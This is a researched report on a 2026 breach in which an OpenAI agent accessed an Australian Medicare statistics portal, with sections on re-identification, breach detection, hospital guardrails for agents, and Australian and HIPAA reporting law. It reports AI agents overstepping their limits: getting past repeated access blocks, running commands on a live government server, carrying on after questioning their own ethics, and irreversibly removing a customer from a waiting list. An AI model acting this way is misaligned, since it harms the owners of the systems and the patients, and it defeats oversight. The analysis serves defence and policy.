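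The department could round the counts to the nearest five, which would make both 40 and hide the difference between them. But if it rounded the spending only to the nearest $100, the totals would be $9,500 and $9,100, and a reader could still tell that someone aged 85 or over had received the medicine. Statisticians therefore have to protect every column, and they often add small random errors as well. They also have to consider tables that other agencies have published or may publish years later.

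An agent could, with little effort, subtract thousands of tables from one another to look for a difference of one, which few people would bother to do. Unpublished tables would make this easier, because they may contain the small counts that the department removed before publication. The risk is greatest for small places, and OpenAI had asked its agent about spending in individual communities.

### The Medicare claims data released in 2016

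Australia has already had a serious case of this kind involving Medicare. In August 2016 the federal health department published a sample of patient data for research on a public website, where anyone could download it. The sample covered about 2.9 million people, or roughly 10% of the population, and contained their Medicare claims from 1984 to 2014 and their subsidised prescriptions from 2003 to 2014.

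These were records about individuals, one line for each service or prescription, with the names removed. The department had encrypted the numbers that identify patients and doctors, shifted the dates by up to two weeks and left out some rare events. Each patient kept the same encrypted number so that researchers could follow a person's care over the years.

Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne found within weeks that they could decrypt the doctors' numbers. They told the department, which took the data offline in September 2016. Copies that people had already downloaded remained in circulation.

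In *Health Data in an Open World* (2017), the same researchers showed that they could also re-identify patients, or work out whom supposedly anonymous data describe, this time without breaking any encryption. They searched the sample for records that matched facts anyone might know about a person, such as sex, year of birth, and the approximate dates of an operation or a child's birth. Many people share a year of birth, but very few of them also had a baby in one particular month and a knee operation in another. When only one record matched, the researchers could see the rest of that patient's claims, potentially including treatment for conditions the person had never made public.

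Using information from the internet, the researchers found unique matches for seven prominent Australians, including three current or former members of parliament and a footballer. A unique match in a 10% sample could still be wrong, because the real person may be among the 90% left out and the record may belong to someone similar. Each additional detail that fits makes a mistake less likely. A patient's relative or employer, who knows more dates than newspapers report, could therefore be more certain than the researchers were.

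They did this by hand, with ordinary database searches. Much of the work was finding public facts about people and comparing them with records, and AI agents now do both well. A department that released a similar file today would have to assume that someone could try the method on everyone in it, not just on seven well-known people.

Nobody has reported any re-identification from the 2026 incident, and the agent is not known to have attempted it. But without the tables, outsiders can't check whether any of the non-public statistics had counts small enough to identify someone.

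### How long intruders go unnoticed

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the access when it happened. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), considers the slow detection the main lesson. He argues that if one of the best-resourced AI laboratories can't detect its own agent probing someone else's system, other organisations that run agents should assume they can't either. Sharma works in the security industry, which sells the dedicated agent monitoring he recommends, but the facts support his premise.

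According to Information Age, Services Australia's security operations centre works around the clock, and its analysts checked the vulnerability overnight once they knew about it. Nobody has explained why the centre detected nothing in June. It may have had no alarms on the statistics site, or too many, or the agent's requests may have looked like normal use.

The NCSC describes the AI frameworks used in current attacks as "noisy", meaning that they produce so much unusual traffic that defenders can easily detect them, although it warns that later versions may be stealthier. OpenAI's agent was probably fairly noisy too, since it tried one approach after another. But this traffic helps defenders only if someone is monitoring the system, and organisations tend to monitor their least sensitive websites the least.

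Six months before the breach, the Australian National Audit Office's *Managing the Privacy of Client Information in Services Australia* (2025) rated Services Australia "partly effective" at managing the privacy of its clients' information. The agency had recorded 6,042 privacy incidents in three years but did not analyse them to assess risk, and it had not written a technology security risk plan that a government direction required. The audit office had raised concerns earlier about who could access the agency's systems, and it found that the agency was not fixing these problems quickly enough given the growing risk.

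The audit examined privacy management and did not test whether the agency could detect an intruder, so it can't explain what happened in June. It found that the agency did some things well, including training staff and monitoring employees' access. But an agency that doesn't look for patterns in known incidents seems less likely to find others. The agency was also slow to report some breaches. It took 50 or more days to notify the privacy regulator of 117 of the 165 serious breaches it reported over seven years, according to iTnews.

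Hospitals may be in a worse position. Cyber Daily describes an audit of four of the 15 local health districts that run public hospitals in New South Wales. Three had no cyber security plan, and none had implemented the state's security policy. The auditors concluded that NSW Health was not effectively managing the risks to its clinical systems. The sample was small, but it included city and regional districts, and the auditors called the failure systemic.

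International figures also suggest that health care organisations are slow to detect breaches. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) put the average time to identify and contain a breach in health care at 279 days, about five weeks longer than the average for all industries. By contrast, Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that intruders in its 2024 investigations went unnoticed for a median of 11 days.

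The gap is wide partly because the companies measure different things. IBM includes the time it takes to contain the breach, and a few very long cases raise its average. Mandiant stops counting at discovery and covers all industries. Its cases also include many ransomware attacks, in which attackers reveal themselves by demanding money.

Services Australia learned of the agent's access after 84 days, which is well within IBM's average, but only because OpenAI told it.

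### What losing an administrative system costs

The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare shows how much damage an intruder can do without breaking into a hospital's clinical systems. The attackers were people using ransomware, and no AI agent is known to have been involved. Change Healthcare, owned by the American health company UnitedHealth Group, passes claims, payments and prior authorization requests between insurers and providers. Most patients had never heard of it, although it handled about 15 billion transactions a year.

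Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, described the attack to Congress in May 2024. On 12 February the criminals used a stolen login to enter a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. They moved through the company's systems and copied data for nine days. On 21 February they encrypted the systems, and UnitedHealth disconnected Change to stop the attack from spreading. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million in bitcoin, but the payment did not guarantee that the criminals would delete the data.

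Hospitals kept treating patients but could not send many of their bills. Pharmacies had trouble checking patients' insurance, and some patients paid full price or waited for their medicines. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March 2024. Of these, 94% reported financial damage and 74% reported direct effects on patient care, including delays in authorising treatment. A third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue.

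Small practices with little money in reserve were especially vulnerable, because they still had to pay wages and rent. UnitedHealth lent providers about $9 billion without interest, and put its own costs from the attack at about $3.1 billion for 2024. Change Healthcare did not fully restore its claims service until November, nine months after the attack.

Counting the people affected took even longer. UnitedHealth first gave the government a placeholder figure of 500 people while it investigated. The number rose to 100 million in October 2024 and 190 million in January 2025. The final figure, from July 2025, was about 192.7 million, more than half the population of the United States.

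An agent could interrupt a system like this without criminal intent. OpenAI says its agent ran commands and wrote files on a live government server while looking for a spending figure. Nothing is known to have broken. On a server that passes claims between thousands of hospitals and insurers, one badly chosen command could stop payments, even if the agent never opened a patient's record.

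## Which technical and organisational guardrails would help, and do hospitals have them?

A hospital can prevent much of the harm its own AI agents might do if it limits the records and systems they can reach and has a person approve the few actions that are hard to undo. When something still goes wrong, logs, live monitoring and a tested way to stop the agent can limit the damage. Most American hospitals that use predictive AI test its accuracy, but this is little evidence that they could restrain or stop an agent. A hospital's rules for its own agents would also not have prevented the Australian breach, because that agent belonged to OpenAI.

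### Limiting what an agent can reach

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. Under this rule, an agent that appeals denied claims could open a patient's chart only while that patient has a denied claim, and could not edit it. Narrow access also limits the damage from prompt injection, because an instruction hidden in a letter cannot make an agent send records it cannot open. It does not stop an agent from making up facts, such as six sessions of physiotherapy that a patient never had.

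Someone has to work out which records each task needs, and some hospital software offers only broad permissions. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), written by a coalition of American health organisations, allows for this by recommending access limits as specific as the system supports. If the limits are too tight, the agent will stall and staff will ask for more access. The hospital then has to resist giving the agent the same access as a clerk.

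Each agent also needs its own account. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals never to run an AI system under an employee's login, and to log both the agent and the person who authorised its work. A separate account lets the hospital see what the agent did and shut it out without locking out an employee, though the account alone prevents nothing. The extra work is mostly administrative, since someone must keep a list of these accounts and close unused ones. Getting accounts outside the hospital is harder, because an insurer may not issue them to programs.

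Passwords that expire quickly help too. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued in May with five other national cyber agencies, recommends replacing permanent passwords and keys with ones that expire when the job is done. If an agent then finds an old password in a shared spreadsheet, the password no longer works.

A hospital can also limit an agent to a fixed list of websites and tools. This works best when the network enforces the limit by blocking requests to any address not on the list. A written instruction to stay on certain sites is weaker, as OpenAI found when one of its models questioned whether its actions were ethical and then carried on. The list must be kept up to date, because if an insurer moves its claims page to a new address, the agent can't reach it until someone updates the entry.

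If OpenAI had limited its agent to a list of official statistics sites, the list would probably have included the Medicare portal, and the agent could still have run commands on the portal's server. The limit therefore has to cover what the agent may do on a site as well as which sites it may visit. A hospital could give its agent a tool that only uploads appeals and checks their status, instead of a general browser.

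### Permissions based on what can be undone

Hospitals usually set access by how sensitive the data are. Hughes, an AI product developer, wants them to ask what an agent can change and also set its permissions by whether anyone can reverse the action. He argues that the usual safeguards for medical AI, such as testing a model on local patients and having someone check its output, all guard against wrong answers, whereas an agent's actions can cause harm even when its answer is right.

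A rule based only on how sensitive the data are would miss some harmful actions. In August, ASD (2026) described an Australian case in which an AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, got around the limit on how far ahead customers could book. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that person back. The data were hardly sensitive, but the same action on a hospital's waiting list for scans could delay a diagnosis.

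The table applies both tests to a few hospital tasks.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Less sensitive data** | Holding a free appointment slot: the agent may act alone | Removing someone from a waiting list: a person approves first |
| **More sensitive data** | Saving a draft appeal: the agent may act alone, with narrow access and a full log | Sending chart notes to an insurer: a person approves first |

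An action can become harder to undo as time passes or as it is repeated. A clerk can restore a cancelled appointment only until another patient takes the slot. Correcting 3,000 wrong billing codes is not as easy as correcting one, so an agent that is allowed to act alone also needs a limit on how many actions it takes before someone checks them.

A hospital can sometimes make an action reversible instead of having someone approve it. It could hold outgoing messages for an hour, or keep a cancelled appointment slot empty until the evening. The delay does little harm in routine work and gives staff or a monitoring program time to notice a mistake, but it helps only if they check before the delay ends.

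In their official guidance, ASD and its partners largely agree with Hughes. They recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They add that the people who design or run the system should decide when the agent needs approval, rather than leaving that to the agent.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide lists actions that should, at minimum, need a person's approval, including changing a medical record, ordering treatment, contacting patients, submitting bills, opening records beyond the immediate clinical context, and anything difficult to reverse. Taken literally, the list would require a clerk to approve every text a scheduling agent sends to a patient, but the guide also allows medium-risk agents to carry out routine actions that the hospital has approved in advance, with periodic review. A hospital therefore has to choose a risk level for each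 agent before it knows how many approvals it needs, and it has a financial reason to choose a low one.

### Watching the agent and stopping it

An agent works too fast for anyone to watch each step. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026) argues that supervision therefore depends on the log. Nearly all certified health software already records who opened which chart and when. For an agent, the paper calls for a log of the whole sequence of steps, so that the hospital can reconstruct how the agent reached a result.

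The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that the log include the agent's goal, the data it read or changed and, where possible, its reasoning. ASD also recommends keeping agents in an environment where they cannot write to their own logs, which would stop them from erasing evidence. Such logs are expensive to store, and ASD warns that they can be very large, repetitive and loosely organised, so a person searching for one improper action may struggle to find it.

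Runtime monitoring means watching what an agent does while it works, so that a person or program can stop it. A simple program can do much of this. Suppose an agent is assigned 80 denied claims, each for a different patient, but opens 83 charts. The monitor compares the charts with the claims, pauses the agent and sends the three unexplained charts to an employee. This check is possible because the hospital knows which claims it assigned, whereas nobody can list in advance every chart a nurse may need.

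This monitor would not detect a false statement in an appeal, because the agent would have opened only the right chart. ASD recommends requiring agents to show the source of the key parts of a response. If the appeal claims six physiotherapy sessions, the software could then require six chart entries and reject the draft if they don't exist.

A hospital also needs a way to stop a misbehaving agent. An off switch is not quite enough, because an agent that stops after cancelling a patient's old appointment but before booking the new one leaves the patient with none. The Health Sector Coordinating Council therefore recommends a control that can interrupt an agent partway through a task, hold its pending actions for a person to review, and save its state for investigators. It wants hospitals to assign this job to named roles and test the procedure at least once a year. Klasko's proposal to let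 frontline staff "pull the plug" depends on this kind of preparation.

When an AI agent stops, staff must do its work by hand. The Council recommends a written fallback procedure, tested yearly, and an estimate of what would happen if the AI were unavailable for an hour, a day, three days or a week. It also warns that employees may lose the skill to do a task that software has done for years. A hospital that dismisses its billing specialists saves money only until the agent stops, and maintaining a credible fallback uses part of that saving.

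### The denied claim with guardrails

The agent appealing a refused knee scan can do most of its work alone, but a billing specialist has to check the appeal before it leaves the hospital, because nobody can recall notes sent to the wrong organisation.

| Step | May the agent act alone? | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Read the refusal | Yes | Access to this claim only |
| Find the physiotherapy notes | Yes | Read-only access to one patient's chart, which ends with the task |
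| Look up the insurer's rules | Yes | A fixed list of insurers' websites |
| Draft the appeal and attach the notes | Yes | Every factual statement linked to a chart entry |
| Check the appeal | No | The specialist sees the patient's name, the linked entries and all attachments |
| Send the appeal | Only after approval | Permission for one upload of the approved files |
| Record the appeal and check for a reply | Yes | May add an entry but not change or delete others |

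The approval only works if software outside the agent enforces it. When the specialist approves the appeal, that software can calculate a short code from the exact contents of the letter and attachments, then calculate it again before the upload. If the agent has changed a page, the codes will differ and the upload will fail.

If the chart contains no physiotherapy notes, the agent should stop and pass the case to the specialist. ASD recommends this as the default whenever an agent is uncertain. Stopping is especially important here because OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst on tasks that might be impossible. A manager who counts only successful appeals would undermine this guardrail. If the insurer asks for more records, the new package needs its own approval.

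### Who can apply each guardrail?

A hospital can't apply all of these guardrails itself. ASD's guidance divides its advice among the developers, vendors and operators of agents. The Medicare breach also involved the owner of an outside system, who had no control over the agent.

| Who | What they can do | Effect in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Train models to respect access controls, keep test agents off the live internet, monitor test runs | Could have prevented the access or revealed it sooner |
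| Software vendor | Build in agent accounts, detailed logs, approval steps and a stop control | None, because no hospital product was involved |
| Hospital | Grant narrow access, decide what needs approval, staff the monitoring, practise the fallback | None, because no hospital ran the agent |
| Owner of an outside system | Fix weaknesses, separate public servers from private ones, watch for unusual requests, read warnings promptly | Could have blocked the agent or detected it |

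The simplest remedy was for OpenAI to keep its agents off the live internet during training and evaluation, which it says it now does. It could have given the agent saved copies of public pages, though such a test shows less about how a model behaves on real sites. Runtime monitoring would also have helped if it had flagged commands sent to someone else's server. OpenAI could then have stopped the agent that morning, and Services Australia might not have waited almost three months for an email.

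Services Australia could have fixed the weakness that let visitors run commands through a public page. Alarms on the site would have given it a second chance to catch the agent. In August, after the breach but before the government knew of it, ASD advised organisations with online services to expect agents that quickly find and exploit weaknesses, and to scan their own software for such weaknesses.

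A hospital runs its own agents and also owns systems that other people's agents may visit. Strict approval rules for its billing agent do not protect an old patient portal that faces the internet. If the hospital can fund only one project this year, repairing a portal with a known weakness is probably the better choice, because that also protects patients from human intruders.

### What health-sector guidance asks for

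Much of the guidance on AI in health care is voluntary. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published their first joint guidance in September 2025. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, confirms that it is non-binding. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists seven elements, including governance, privacy, data security and continued quality monitoring. Hospitals may also report AI safety problems voluntarily.

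In June 2026, CHAI released guides to putting the principles into practice, and the Joint Commission began certifying hospitals that show they have the governance, safeguards and monitoring in place, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Certification may push hospitals harder than a list of principles, because patients and insurers can see which hospitals have it. It will be a useful sign of readiness for agents only if the assessors ask for evidence such as a stop test.

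The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide is much more specific about agents. Almost 500 organisations belong to the working group behind it, including hospitals, insurers and technology companies. The guide often uses the word "must", but it is voluntary according to its disclaimer, so a hospital has to turn each "must" into a rule of its own. One of the three people who led the work is from Google, and another is from Censinet, which sells risk management software to hospitals. They have relevant experience, but also an interest in guidance that lets hospitals keep buying AI.

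Other American bodies have added less guidance on administrative agents. The American Medical Association's October framework, as Vaidya describes it, has four questions about which tasks an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable. It covers agents with clinical functions, so a billing agent could fall outside it. The American Hospital Association has forwarded advice to its members on designing and operating agents safely.

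NHS England has a stricter rule for agents built on Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. Its document *Microsoft 365 Copilot* tells staff that these agents "should not access patient health record systems or triage systems". This rule is far easier to check than one about proper use of records, and it would stop the denied-claim agent at its second step. The restriction is workable for the NHS partly because the NHS has little need to argue with insurers and because Microsoft's office software was never meant to be a clinical system. A separate *Copilot Extensibility Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) covers agents that staff build themselves on the shared NHS.net system.

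NHS England allows AI to draft clinical notes. Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025, partly updated in July 2026) covers software that listens to a consultation and writes it up. Clinicians must check and correct the text before it enters the record, and they remain responsible for its accuracy, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*. In October the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in health care, National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* reports. The monitoring the government announced applies to medical devices, which would not usually include an agent that only books appointments.

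Australian guidance is written either for clinicians or for government agencies. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) advises clinicians on what to do before, during and after using an AI tool with patients. In June 2026, the month of the breach, Australia's health ministers urged public and private hospitals to strengthen their governance of AI, Pulse+IT reported.

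For government agencies, the Digital Transformation Agency has added advice on agents to its technical standard for AI, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. Like the hospital guidance, this advice is written for the organisation that runs the agent. Services Australia could use it for an agent of its own, but OpenAI was running the agent in June.

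### How ready are hospitals?

The best survey evidence comes from ONC, which found that most American hospitals with predictive AI test and monitor at least some of it. That finding doesn't cover AI agents, and the American Hospital Association's 2025 survey did not count agents separately, so neither shows how many hospitals could stop an agent.

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed the association's 2023 survey and found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked their accuracy on the hospital's own data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to have done these checks. Many small rural hospitals have neither advantage. ONC has also found that small and rural hospitals are less likely to use predictive AI, so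 they have fewer systems to monitor but also less practice in monitoring them.

Kiteworks' *CISA Drew the Red Lines on Agentic AI* reports that 60% of organisations can't quickly shut down a misbehaving AI agent, and 63% can't enforce limits on what an agent is used for. The figures are not specific to hospitals, and Kiteworks sells software for controlling sensitive data, so it profits from concern about these problems. The figures at least suggest that a hospital should test its shutdown procedure before relying on it.

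The guidance makes some allowance for hospital size. For hospitals with fewer than 200 beds, the Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests that an existing safety or compliance committee oversee AI, with one manager coordinating part-time. It suggests a separate committee only once a hospital has, for example, five AI systems or one high-risk system. Small hospitals can also rely mainly on security tests their vendors supply. The Joint Commission's certificate is open to critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural.

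A part-time coordinator can't watch an agent at night, however, and a small hospital is unlikely to build its own monitoring program, so it will depend on whatever its EHR company includes. If the product limits the agent's access and keeps full logs by default, a rural hospital could be nearly as well protected as a large one. If those protections are optional extras, the hospitals least able to notice a problem will probably lack them.

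### Do the guardrails cost too much?

The main objection to human approval is that it brings back some of the work that the hospital paid to remove. Roberts and Kowalczyk write that if nobody reviews an agent's request to an insurer, that is because avoiding the review was "the entire point of building the agent".

The more steps a person must approve, the less staff time an AI agent saves. Suppose a hospital appeals 400 denials a week and each appeal takes 30 minutes by hand, for a total of 200 hours. If an agent writes the appeals and a specialist spends five minutes checking each one, the work takes about 33 hours, which saves about five sixths of the staff time. If the specialist must also approve ten earlier steps in each appeal, at a minute per step, the work takes 100 hours and the saving falls to half.

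Skipping the check may also save less than it seems to. Roberts and Kowalczyk cite a recent evaluation of long health care tasks, including prior authorization, in which agents finished the whole task only a fraction of the time and did even worse when they had to repeat it several times in a row. An unreviewed mistake leads to another refusal a week later, and an employee then has to work out what the agent did. Roberts and Kowalczyk both work for health software companies, so they have little reason to exaggerate agents' weaknesses.

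A more serious worry is that the specialist will stop reading the appeals. Hospitals have long had this problem with the warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of the research, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such warnings. Many of the overrides were reasonable, because the systems gave so many irrelevant warnings, but people who get used to dismissing those can miss an important one. A specialist who has approved 200 correct appeals in a row may well approve the next without opening the attachments.

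This is a good argument for asking for fewer approvals, but a weak one for dropping them altogether. A hospital can also measure whether its reviewers read what they approve. Each month it could add a few test appeals containing another patient's notes to the queue, blocked from being sent, and count how many the specialists catch. If they catch two out of ten, the approval step does little to catch errors, and the hospital should change the screen or the workload.

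Monitoring also takes staff time, and how much depends on how well the hospital can describe normal behaviour. A program can compare charts with assigned claims at almost no cost per claim, but a person who understands billing has to decide whether an unusual search was justified. Too many false alarms will cause the same fatigue as the drug warnings. METR found that routine monitoring could have caught all 18 incidents in its own tests, which suggests that the effort can be worthwhile, although a hospital has fewer specialists to do it.

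ASD and its partners think organisations should for now put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. They also recommend giving an agent more independence in stages, which would let a hospital check less as evidence builds up. This takes more evidence than it may seem. If specialists check 300 appeals and find none with the wrong patient's notes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, by a standard statistical rule. At 400 appeals a week, that would be about four wrong disclosures a week. After 3,000 clean appeals, or seven and a half weeks of work, the upper limit falls to about 0.1%, or one wrong disclosure every two and a half weeks. These limits assume that the specialists notice every error. The count should also start again when the vendor installs a new model.

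## Who must report, and who is answerable, when an agent gets into health data?

In Australia and the United States, the duty to report a breach of health data falls mainly on the organisation that held the data. A company whose AI agent gets in from outside, as OpenAI's did, may have no duty to tell that organisation. It may not have committed a crime either, because both countries' computer offences depend on what a person intended or knew. The Australian government plans to close part of this gap with a law in 2027, while the US Congress appears to have passed nothing comparable.

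### The Australian offence and the problem of intent

Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, meaning data protected by a control such as a login. Prosecutors must prove that a person meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, writes that intent could be difficult to prove when an AI model acts on its own or outside its parameters.

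When someone breaks into a website by hand, each step is evidence of what they intended. OpenAI's researchers decided to ask the agent about spending on medicines and to let it use the internet. Nothing published suggests that any of them told it to get past the portal's limits, or knew at the time that it had. The agent chose to do that, but it is not a legal person, so a court can't convict it or simply treat its choices as those of the staff who started it.

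Lawyers could also dispute whether the data were restricted, since the agent needed no private account or password. The repeated blocks that Albanese described would help the prosecution argue that they were. The test file may also fall under a separate offence, section 477.2, which covers unauthorised changes to data. But that offence also requires the person to be reckless about impairing the data or access to it, and a small test file probably impaired nothing.

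A company can be guilty even if no employee planned the offence. Under the Code, a court can attribute intention to a company that authorised or permitted the conduct, including through a corporate culture that tolerated it. A prosecutor might argue that a developer tolerated break-ins if it rewarded agents for finding answers and never checked how they found them. This would be hard to prove for the June breach, because OpenAI says it discovered the problem only after the Hugging Face attack in July. It would be easier to prove for a similar breach next year, because AI companies could no longer plausibly claim that the risk was new to them.

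Some cases will involve even less intent than OpenAI's. Sparke Helmore describes three incidents that Anthropic, a rival developer, reported on 30 July. Anthropic's model had compromised three organisations' systems from a partner's test environment, after a misunderstanding about whether the environment had internet access. Sparke Helmore also expects difficulty collecting evidence across borders. In the Medicare case, an American company holds the logs and employs the staff who could explain them.

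The legal advice that Albanese promised in September was also to cover whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. The government appears to have announced no referral since. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. Information Age reports that several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution. It also reports that Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

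*Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, says it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. It also says the information the agent took has since become public, but does not explain how. If the information is now public, a prosecutor would have little harm to show a court.

### When an Australian organisation must notify

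Since February 2018, organisations and agencies under the federal Privacy Act have had to report an "eligible data breach" to the people affected and to the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2023* explains the requirement. In the simplest case, someone gains unauthorised access to personal information and the access is likely to cause a person serious harm. An organisation that suspects such a breach has 30 days to assess it. If it confirms the breach, it must notify as soon as practicable.

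A table of medicine spending isn't personal information unless a reader can work out whom it describes. Based on the accounts published so far, Services Australia therefore had no duty to notify anyone under this scheme. That would change if a non-public table contains a count small enough to identify a patient and identifying that patient was likely to cause serious harm.

Even if the agent had reached patients' files, the duty to notify would have fallen on Services Australia, which held them. OpenAI might have broken other privacy rules, such as the requirement to collect personal information only by lawful and fair means. But the scheme does not clearly require an intruder to tell its victim. If an agency hasn't noticed the intruder, its 30 days to assess the breach don't start.

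Since June 2025, patients have also been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy, but they have to show that the invasion was intentional or reckless. Sparke Helmore doubts that an individual could get evidence of what an AI company did.

#### The national health record

My Health Record, the national system that holds summaries of patients' medical history, has stricter rules. Under the My Health Records Act, the organisations that run or use the system must report unauthorised collection, use or disclosure of health information in a record, as well as events that may have compromised the system's security. This duty applies even without evidence that serious harm is likely, so an agent that got into the system could trigger a report even if it read nothing.

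Breach notifications about My Health Record are rare. OAIC's *Annual report of the Australian Information Commissioner's activities* records 18 in 2024–25, down from 39 the year before. Fewer breaches may have happened, or organisations may have noticed fewer of them. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's agent reached My Health Record, which is separate from the Medicare statistics portal.

### The Australian review and the law planned for 2027

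In its *Terms of Reference*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked the taskforce to consider in its rapid review reporting duties, information-sharing between agencies, and whether current offences and penalties deter "AI-driven cyber incidents".

| Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rapid review by the taskforce | Finished; the government published 18 recommendations on 10 November but withheld the report |
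| Advice on offences and police referral | The government has announced no charge or referral |
| Parliament's AI committee | Questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| AI safety regulator | Planned |
| Criminal law reform | Officials are to consider options |
| AI standards legislation | The government plans to introduce it in 2027 |

*Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) states that the government has already established the regulator, but Information Age and ABC News both describe it as planned. The article lists six standards for AI companies. They would have to keep security controls at every stage of development and use, manage serious risks, tell the government about cybersecurity incidents, allow independent assessment, publish their safety frameworks, and adapt as the rules change. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments.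 The regulator could impose heavy penalties, but the government has not said how large they would be.

The duty to report matters most when, as here, the victim hasn't noticed the breach. According to Bot Mutiny, the review recommends that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time, and that the reports cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. It doesn't give a number of days. If the law only requires companies to report "rapidly", a company could still argue, as OpenAI's Jason Kwon did, that it needed more facts first.

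The review also suggests protecting companies that report incidents and near misses. Its model is Australia's existing "limited use" protection, which restricts how officials can use what a company tells them about a cyber incident. The new protection would encourage companies to report early, but a regulator might then find it harder to punish them for what they report. Near misses are worth including, since OpenAI was slow to tell the Institute of Health and Welfare about its agents' failed attempts there.

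Under the proposed criminal offence, the prosecution would no longer need to prove that a person intended the break-in. A company would be guilty of "failure to prevent" if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials, with a defence for those that had adequate procedures. Much would depend on which steps a court considers reasonable. Keeping test agents off the live internet, as OpenAI says it now does, would be an obvious candidate.

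Toby Walsh, an AI researcher whom Bot Mutiny quotes from the Guardian, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". The recommended offence, as published, however, applies to companies. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asks where the government will find people able to test models and investigate incidents. The question is fair, because the regulator would have to read and understand an AI company's logs.

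Outsiders can't judge how well the recommendations fit the findings, because the government has kept the report secret, a decision Albanese linked to national security. Marles said the report shows that Australia has "really good" cybersecurity protections, which is hard to reconcile with what happened at Services Australia. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June breach would have violated the planned law.

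### HIPAA and its 60 days

In the United States, the privacy rules of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) apply to insurers, clearing houses that process claims, and nearly all hospitals and doctors. They also apply to "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for these organisations.

HIPAA treats any impermissible access, use or disclosure of unencrypted patient data as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the data were compromised. To show this, it must assess at least what the data were, who received them, whether anyone actually viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk. If it can't, it must notify patients without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days after discovering the breach. A breach counts as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable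 diligence.

#### A contractor's billing agent exposes records

Suppose a billing company runs an AI agent for a hospital. On 1 March the agent saves 600 patients' bills to a public web page, and the company notices on 21 March. All the patients live in one state.

| Who must give notice | To whom | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Billing company | The hospital | 20 May |
| Hospital | The 600 patients | 19 July |
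| Hospital | The US health department | 19 July |
| Hospital | Prominent news media in the state | 19 July |

These dates assume everyone waits as long as possible, which could count as unreasonable delay. Even so, a patient might learn of the exposure 140 days after it happened. Hospitals often shorten the first interval by contract. For a breach affecting fewer than 500 people, the hospital would not have to tell the media and could report to the department after the end of the year.

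The dates also change if the billing company is the hospital's "agent" in the older legal sense, meaning it acts for the hospital and under its control. The law then treats the hospital as having discovered the breach on 21 March, and all notices are due by 20 May. If the AI developer runs the model on its own servers and patient data pass through them, the developer is normally a business associate too and must tell the billing company.

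HIPAA excuses some good-faith mistakes by staff, such as opening the wrong chart at work, if the information isn't improperly used or disclosed afterwards. The exception refers to workforce members and people acting under the organisation's authority. If a hospital's own AI agent opened the wrong chart, the hospital would have to argue that the exception extends to software, and it is unclear whether the government would agree.

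#### A developer's agent enters without a contract

Suppose an AI developer's research agent enters the hospital's record system on 1 March and reads 600 charts. The developer has no contract with the hospital. If it takes as long as OpenAI did, it will document the incident by 24 April and email the hospital on 23 May.

HIPAA does not require even that email. The developer handled patient data, but not on the hospital's behalf, so it is not a business associate. State breach laws mostly place the duty on organisations that own or keep the data. The developer may still write for fear of a lawsuit, since silence would look bad in court, but that is a weaker incentive than a deadline.

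The hospital still has to tell the patients, the health department and the media, though it neither chose the agent nor gave it access. It has until 22 July if it discovered the breach on the day the email arrived. Leaving the email unread for a week probably wouldn't extend the deadline, because a diligent organisation would have checked the inbox. Some states allow much less time. California gives its licensed hospitals 15 business days after they detect the access.

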